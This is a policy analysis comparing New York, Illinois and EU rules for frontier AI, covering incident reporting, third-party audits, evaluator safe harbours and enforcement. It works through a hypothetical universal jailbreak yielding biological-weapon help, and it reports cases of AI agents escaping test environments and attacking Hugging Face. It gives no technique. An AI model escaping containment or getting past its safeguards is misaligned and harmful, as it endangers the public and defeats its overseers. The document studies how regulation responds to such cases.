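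It is less clear what happens if nobody reads the email. xAI answered Rich Barton-Cooper's jailbreak report with an automated message. A developer that responded the same way to evidence of a real incident could argue that it had not learned the facts, but a court might reject that argument if the developer had told people to write to that address.

As in California, proof that a model is dangerous does not count as an incident, so it does not start the reporting deadline, and the developer can keep an outsider's report of it private. The outsider can send the finding to DIGIT, which accepts reports from the public but has to review only those from developers.

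Illinois's 72-hour deadline also starts once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Both states copied California's 24-hour warning requirement for incidents that pose an imminent risk to life. New York has said that this warning does not replace the report to DIGIT, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

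### What the Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* calls its audit requirement the first in the nation. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a large developer has followed the act's rules on planning and transparency. The developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and avoid misleading statements about those risks. The act does not require the auditor to test what a model can do or try to get past its safeguards.

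The plan must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it uses outside assessors. If a company promises to test every model for biological risks before release, the auditor can ask for the records. But the act sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a company that promises little can pass the audit easily. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes California's law for the same reason, saying it would let a company announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks.

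The audit also does not cover the act's separate section on incident reports. An auditor would look at how a company handles incidents only because the plan has to cover the subject.

The developer chooses the auditor, who needs no state licence but must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether the ban rules out Accenture, which has a business relationship with Anthropic, or METR, which uses free computing from the companies it evaluates.

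Auditors get access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer can make them read the material on its premises, forbid notes and copies, and impose confidentiality terms.

The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The duty to have a plan also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who began work that month would have very little compliance to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the first reports may take a year or more to appear.

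### Who sees the audit report

The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls and describes the methods used. The developer receives this report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

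The developer redacts the report, and may remove trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials can ask to see the report, but the act allows redactions in their copy too. Legislators evidently expected officials to get some unredacted reports, because they exempted those reports from the public records law, but the act gives officials no clear right to demand them.

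An auditor who discovers a dangerous capability has no duty under the act to warn the state, other developers or the public. The auditor must include the discovery in the report only if it bears on compliance. The auditor could try the channel the state provides for reports from the public, but the auditor's confidentiality terms might forbid it. The act's ban on contracts that silence people protects only certain employees of the developer.

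SB 315 amended Illinois's Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of the AI law in good faith. As worded, this protects staff at auditing firms as well as at developers. But a dangerous capability is not in itself a violation, and a developer can still choose another auditing firm the following year.

### A universal jailbreak two weeks before release

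Suppose that on 1 March 2029 an auditor finds a universal jailbreak that gets a large developer's new model to give detailed help with biological weapons. The model is due for release on 15 March. The auditor must have either done more testing than Illinois requires or come across the jailbreak in the developer's own records.

| Stage | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March: the auditor finds the jailbreak | No duty on the auditor or developer to report it | No duty either, and the audit contract may forbid the auditor to tell outsiders |
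| 15 March: the developer releases the model | It must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results | The same |
| The auditor finishes the report | The act requires no audit | The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the copy to the state |
| Someone uses the jailbreak to kill more than 50 people | The developer must report to DIGIT within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that this has happened | The same deadline, with reports to the agency and the attorney general |

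The developer's own plan mostly determines whether it can lawfully release the model. If the plan rules out release while a universal jailbreak remains unfixed, releasing the model would violate both states' laws, since each penalises large developers that break their own plans. The auditor's report would have to describe the departure from the plan, but the report might not appear until months after the release. If the plan only requires the developer to consider test results before release, the developer can release the model without fixing the jailbreak, as long as it has considered the results.

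The report published on 15 March must cover assessments that the company made under its plan, so it might not have to include a jailbreak found in a separate compliance audit. However, the company could not tell the public that no outsider had found a universal jailbreak, because both laws prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Suppose instead that a criminal used the jailbreak to poison ten people. The developer might still not have to report it, because nobody would have stolen the weights, the model would have done what its user asked, and ten victims are fewer than the 50 in the definition of a catastrophic risk.

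The auditor can help most on 1 March by telling the developer, which still has two weeks to fix the safeguards or postpone the release. Neither law requires the auditor to do this immediately, but a sensible audit contract would.

### Cost, competence and independence

Few people have the skills needed for an audit. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work (CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). His reply addresses the number of auditors better than it addresses Linero's point about standards. Checking whether a company kept its own promises takes less subjective judgment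 than deciding whether its model is safe, but it also reveals less about how dangerous the model is.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing patchwork of state rules. Illinois's audit requirement adds to these rules and their cost, and both states charge large developers for the cost of running the state programmes. But the revenue threshold protects small companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315.

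The greater concern is that an auditor who depends on a developer for repeat business will be reluctant to criticise it. Illinois bars payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses the next year's auditor. A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would go further. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited auditors. The state could withdraw accreditation and temporarily bar auditors' staff from taking jobs with developers. The auditor, not the developer, would publish the summary, and would also check whether the developer's redactions and public statements were justified.

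In late October, two New York legislators proposed a broader RAISE Act 2.0, under which state-licensed examiners would assess companies' safety practices. In StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), Ben Snyder of Encode AI said the state needs experts who can question companies' claims "without companies being able to run circles around them". The proposal would also make developers report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours. That requirement could finally cover a dangerous capability found in a test, depending on how regulators interpreted "significant".

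Neither bill is known to have passed. An earlier version of the RAISE Act also required audits, but lawmakers dropped that requirement after negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

New York has opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' plans (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*). Its testers' pay won't depend on pleasing a developer, but they will presumably still need permission to test unreleased models.

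### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override both laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Also in June, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the three states' rules into federal law and then pre-empt the states (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

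A single national rule would be simpler for companies whose models are available in every state. The Springfield Business Journal quoted Pritzker as replying that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. Under the state laws, New York can accept equivalent federal incident reports, as long as DIGIT gets copies, and Illinois can accept a federal regime in place of its own only if that regime includes comparable audits.

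Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, regularly review developers and their models, and report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the government within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws do not require evaluators to warn the government of dangers. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that developers might pay the evaluators under Anthropic's bill, which would create the same conflict of interest as in Illinois.

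Even this duty might not cover the jailbreak found on 1 March. The auditor could reasonably conclude that a technique known to one person, for a model nobody else can use yet, poses no imminent risk. The risk could become imminent on release day, when it would be too late to fix the safeguards before the public can use the model.

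## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, a developer can usually keep a dangerous test result from the state as long as nobody has come to harm. The European Union's AI Act makes that harder. Before releasing a model, companies that follow the Act's code of practice have to explain to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, why the model's risks are acceptable, and they have to correct the explanation if new evidence undermines it. The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Outside evaluators still have no duty to report what they find.

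The Act describes the duties only briefly. The Commission published the code, a voluntary guide to meeting them, on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, available from the Future of Life Institute as *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most capable models. A company that does not sign the code must show another way that it complies with the Act.

### Which developers have to comply

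The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less, for instance because of its abilities or its number of users. Developers outside the EU have the same duties once they put a model on the European market. Releasing the weights under an open licence does not exempt them, according to the news site Arab48 (2026).

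These developers must test their models (including by attacking them), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code. In the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

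### Serious incidents and harmless test results

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

All of these are harms that have already happened, so an evaluator who shows that a model can help design a pathogen, or who finds a universal jailbreak, has not found a serious incident. But the EU sets a much lower threshold of harm for reporting than the American states do. If a criminal used a jailbroken model to poison ten people, the developer might not have to report it in New York, but probably would in the EU.

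The code's deadlines for the first report run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to the harm is enough to require a report.

| Result of the incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights | 5 days |
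| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

Cybersecurity breaches appear in these deadlines but not in the Act's definition of a serious incident, and the code states that the Act's definitions prevail. A company could therefore argue that a breach that caused no damage was not a serious incident.

The code calls an event a near miss when a serious incident could have happened but did not. The company does not have to file an incident report for a near miss, but it may have to update the risk report it has given the AI Office. A model that escapes from a test and reaches a hospital's network without disrupting it has clearly come close to a serious incident. It is less clear that a model has done so when it gives dangerous instructions to a researcher who does not intend to use them.

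### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that it does not cover test escapes like those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

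The text gives the official's view some support, because the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was unplanned. It may also matter that one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already in limited release, while the other was never on the market.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who make a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The dispute would then be about whether the companies had prepared properly rather than what the models did. Poor preparation is probably easier to prove from the companies' own records.

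### Four routes to the AI Office

| Route | Who starts it | Evidence needed | Confidentiality | What the AI Office can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's risk report | The developer | All test results relevant to systemic risk, with samples | The Office gets the full text; the public gets a summary at most | Request more samples and information |
| External evaluation under the code | The developer, which chooses the evaluators | Tests that meet the code's scientific standards | Evaluators protect trade secrets | The same, because the results arrive with the risk report |
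| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk | Panel members sign confidentiality declarations | Request information, evaluate the model or demand measures |
| Commission evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting a board of member states | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | Experts must keep business secrets | Demand safeguards, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

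The Act's confidentiality rules always require the Commission to protect trade secrets and other sensitive information. Article 93 gives the Commission the power to demand measures, and a company that ignores a demand risks a fine.

#### The developer's risk report

A signatory must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, though the Office can allow up to 15 more business days for the full version. The report must justify the decision to release the model and explain whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describe the access and resources that evaluators had. The signatory can redact the Office's copy only where national security law requires it. An American developer could therefore have to leave out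 classified results, such as those from the NNSA's tests of models for nuclear risks.

A company must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for releasing the model no longer holds. An alarming finding that has caused no harm is most likely to reach the Office this way. Suppose a company released a model because its safeguards had withstood every biology-related attack, and a university then found a universal jailbreak. The company would have to reassess the risk and send the Office the updated report within five business days of approving it.

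The weakness is that the company judges whether the finding matters and only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". It can't simply ignore published work, because the code requires it to look for relevant information in places such as research papers and social media. But if a researcher reports a jailbreak privately, the Office may have no way to know that the company should have updated anything.

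#### Alerts from the scientific panel

In June 2026, the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the scientific panel for two years. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can use information it has gathered itself, and can ask the Commission to demand more information from a developer.

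This standard is fairly easy to meet because it requires neither harm nor proof. It also doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, so it suits a finding that a company has ignored. The European Commission publishes the panel members' names. One is Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who co-wrote the essay about xAI's automated reply to a jailbreak report. A researcher could approach any member, who would have to persuade the panel.

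An alert does not oblige the AI Office to act, and panel members' confidentiality declarations may prevent them from telling the researcher the outcome. As far as is known, the panel has not yet issued an alert.

#### Evaluations by the Commission

The AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the Office does not have enough information to judge whether the developer complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Digital Omnibus, a recent package of amendments to the Act, left this article unchanged.

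*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The European Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, up to the level the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so the developer might never learn what the testers asked. Evaluators such as METR and SecureBio have to negotiate for much less access.

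The Commission could have difficulty finding experts. It has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months when it judges their independence. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify them, but many experienced evaluators have worked with the leading companies. Experts must also keep confidential information secret and have adequate security, and the developer can object to the Commission's choice.

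The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so a dangerous capability would not be enough by itself. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its findings.

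### The code's rules for outside evaluators

Before release, signatories must have independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks. These risks always include loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Evaluators need relevant expertise, good information security and a commitment to protect trade secrets.

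The evaluators should get access to a version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's internal workings and chain of thought. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. OpenAI, a signatory, gave SecureBio four days for Astra, which looks inadequate by that measure. OpenAI could reply that 20 days is not a fixed minimum and includes time to design a test, which SecureBio may already have done.

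The evaluators must be financially independent of the developer and reach their conclusions free from its control. Signatories must include the evaluators' available reports in the risk report while leaving the evaluators in control of publishing their own findings. The requirement that OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol fits poorly with that principle, but it may still comply with the code's wording, because the code also preserves existing confidentiality obligations.

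#### When a developer can do without them

The first of two exceptions is for a model that is at least about as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have been through the full risk assessment, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and must not create materially different dangers. The exception is sensible for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but it would rarely cover a new flagship.

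The other exception applies if the company can't find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must explain this to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company could also fail to find any because it offered too little time or insisted on a veto over publication. The code doesn't say what terms the company must offer.

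Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has called the use of outside experts an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's articles require testing but don't require outsiders to do it. That requirement is in the code, so a company that hasn't signed the code might dispute Virkkunen's reading.

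#### Access and protection after release

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, unless the model meets the code's definition of "similarly safe or safer". The access covers the most capable version on the market and a version with the fewest safeguards, including both versions' chains of thought where available. Signatories choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria. They may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

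The code then provides a safe harbour. A signatory may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing its model or publishing their findings, as long as they:

- do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- do not deliberately misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law;
- do not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
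- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure must limit any delay in publication to 30 business days after the company learns of a finding, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase a systemic risk.

These terms are considerably better than what American companies promise elsewhere. The ban on technical retaliation presumably covers closing an account, which Anthropic's public safe harbour does not rule out. The code also sets a 30-day limit, whereas Anthropic's biology bounty requires secrecy with no end date. The code's exception for dangerous disclosures would hardly justify all of that secrecy.

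The safe harbour is part of the rules on evaluators whom the company has selected for access, so a bounty participant or a stranger testing through an ordinary account may not qualify. The code is also voluntary and gives evaluators no obvious way to sue a signatory that breaks the promise, although the AI Office could treat the breach as evidence that the company isn't following the code.

### The first four months of enforcement

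The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies, but the Commission named none of them.

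The July test escapes have since become the main case. Commission officials said both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before the public knew (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI went public a day after it linked its tests to Hugging Face, so its earlier briefing to the Commission was well within the code's five-day limit, if it counted as a report. Anthropic took about a week to publish, so whether it met the limit depends on when it told the Commission.

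The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October and then contributed questions for the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said the Office sent these questions on 6 November, though Bloomberg's sources said it approached the companies in October.

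Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. As in California, a short deadline helps little in such cases.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December. As of 6 December, the Commission had said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

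### Criticisms of the system

In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* argued that European regulators depended on companies to volunteer access. OpenAI had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but after four or five meetings Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos, which UK AISI had already tested. The Commission can now demand access under threat of a fine. It is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These changes largely answer the legal part of the criticism, but the Commission is not known to have used Article 92 and has yet to show that its staff can run difficult tests.

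The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had raised the staffing problem themselves in a statement published with the code. They called the code the best framework of its kind, but wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 people, recruit much faster and offer better pay. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. If it does, the Office could spend much of its time on reports about fairly ordinary models.

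They also asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel. The Commission has since launched one, along with a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says the Office will treat the information it receives confidentially. None of the three channels is designed for outside evaluators. The whistleblower tool is for people who work with a developer, who might include staff at METR or SecureBio, and the complaint tool covers AI systems such as chatbots, not the models behind them.

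The Commission may also come under political pressure. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase tension. Civil society groups are urging European leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### A university test of an open-weight model

Suppose a researcher at a Belgian university downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese developer that has not signed the code. The researcher runs the model on the university's cluster, and it gives what looks like accurate help with a biological weapon, though nobody has been harmed.

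The Act does not require the researcher or the university to tell anyone. The code's safe harbour does not apply, but the researcher hardly needs it, because the developer can't see the tests or close an account. The researcher can publish the scores, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Publishing the answers would be reckless, and could also break export rules on sensitive technology. In 2012, the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before publishing research on bird flu.

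The developer's duties depend on whether the model is on the EU market, which it probably is if Europeans can freely download it, and on whether it has systemic risk. The researcher can estimate the computing power used in training with a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, only the parameters active for each token count. A model with 40 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would have needed about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold. With 60 billion, it would have needed about 1.08 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the developer hasn't published the number of tokens, the panel can still alert the AI Office that the model seems to meet the criteria.

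Even if the model has systemic risk, the developer has no serious incident to report. The Act requires it to assess and reduce the risk, but it has not signed the code, so it has not promised to update a Model Report when somebody sends it new evidence. If the model had escaped from the cluster and seriously and irreversibly disrupted a hospital's operations, the developer would have to report that without undue delay once it knew, though the code's two-day deadline would not bind it.

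The researcher should probably tell the developer and a member of the scientific panel at the same time. The AI Office could then download the weights and repeat the test without anyone's permission. It would need its Article 92 powers only for things the developer hasn't released, such as the training code. It could also demand that the developer withdraw the model, but people would keep their copies, and a developer with no business in Europe might not pay a fine. Neither Article 90 nor Article 92 requires the Office to warn health agencies or DNA suppliers, so the researcher may have to contact them directly.
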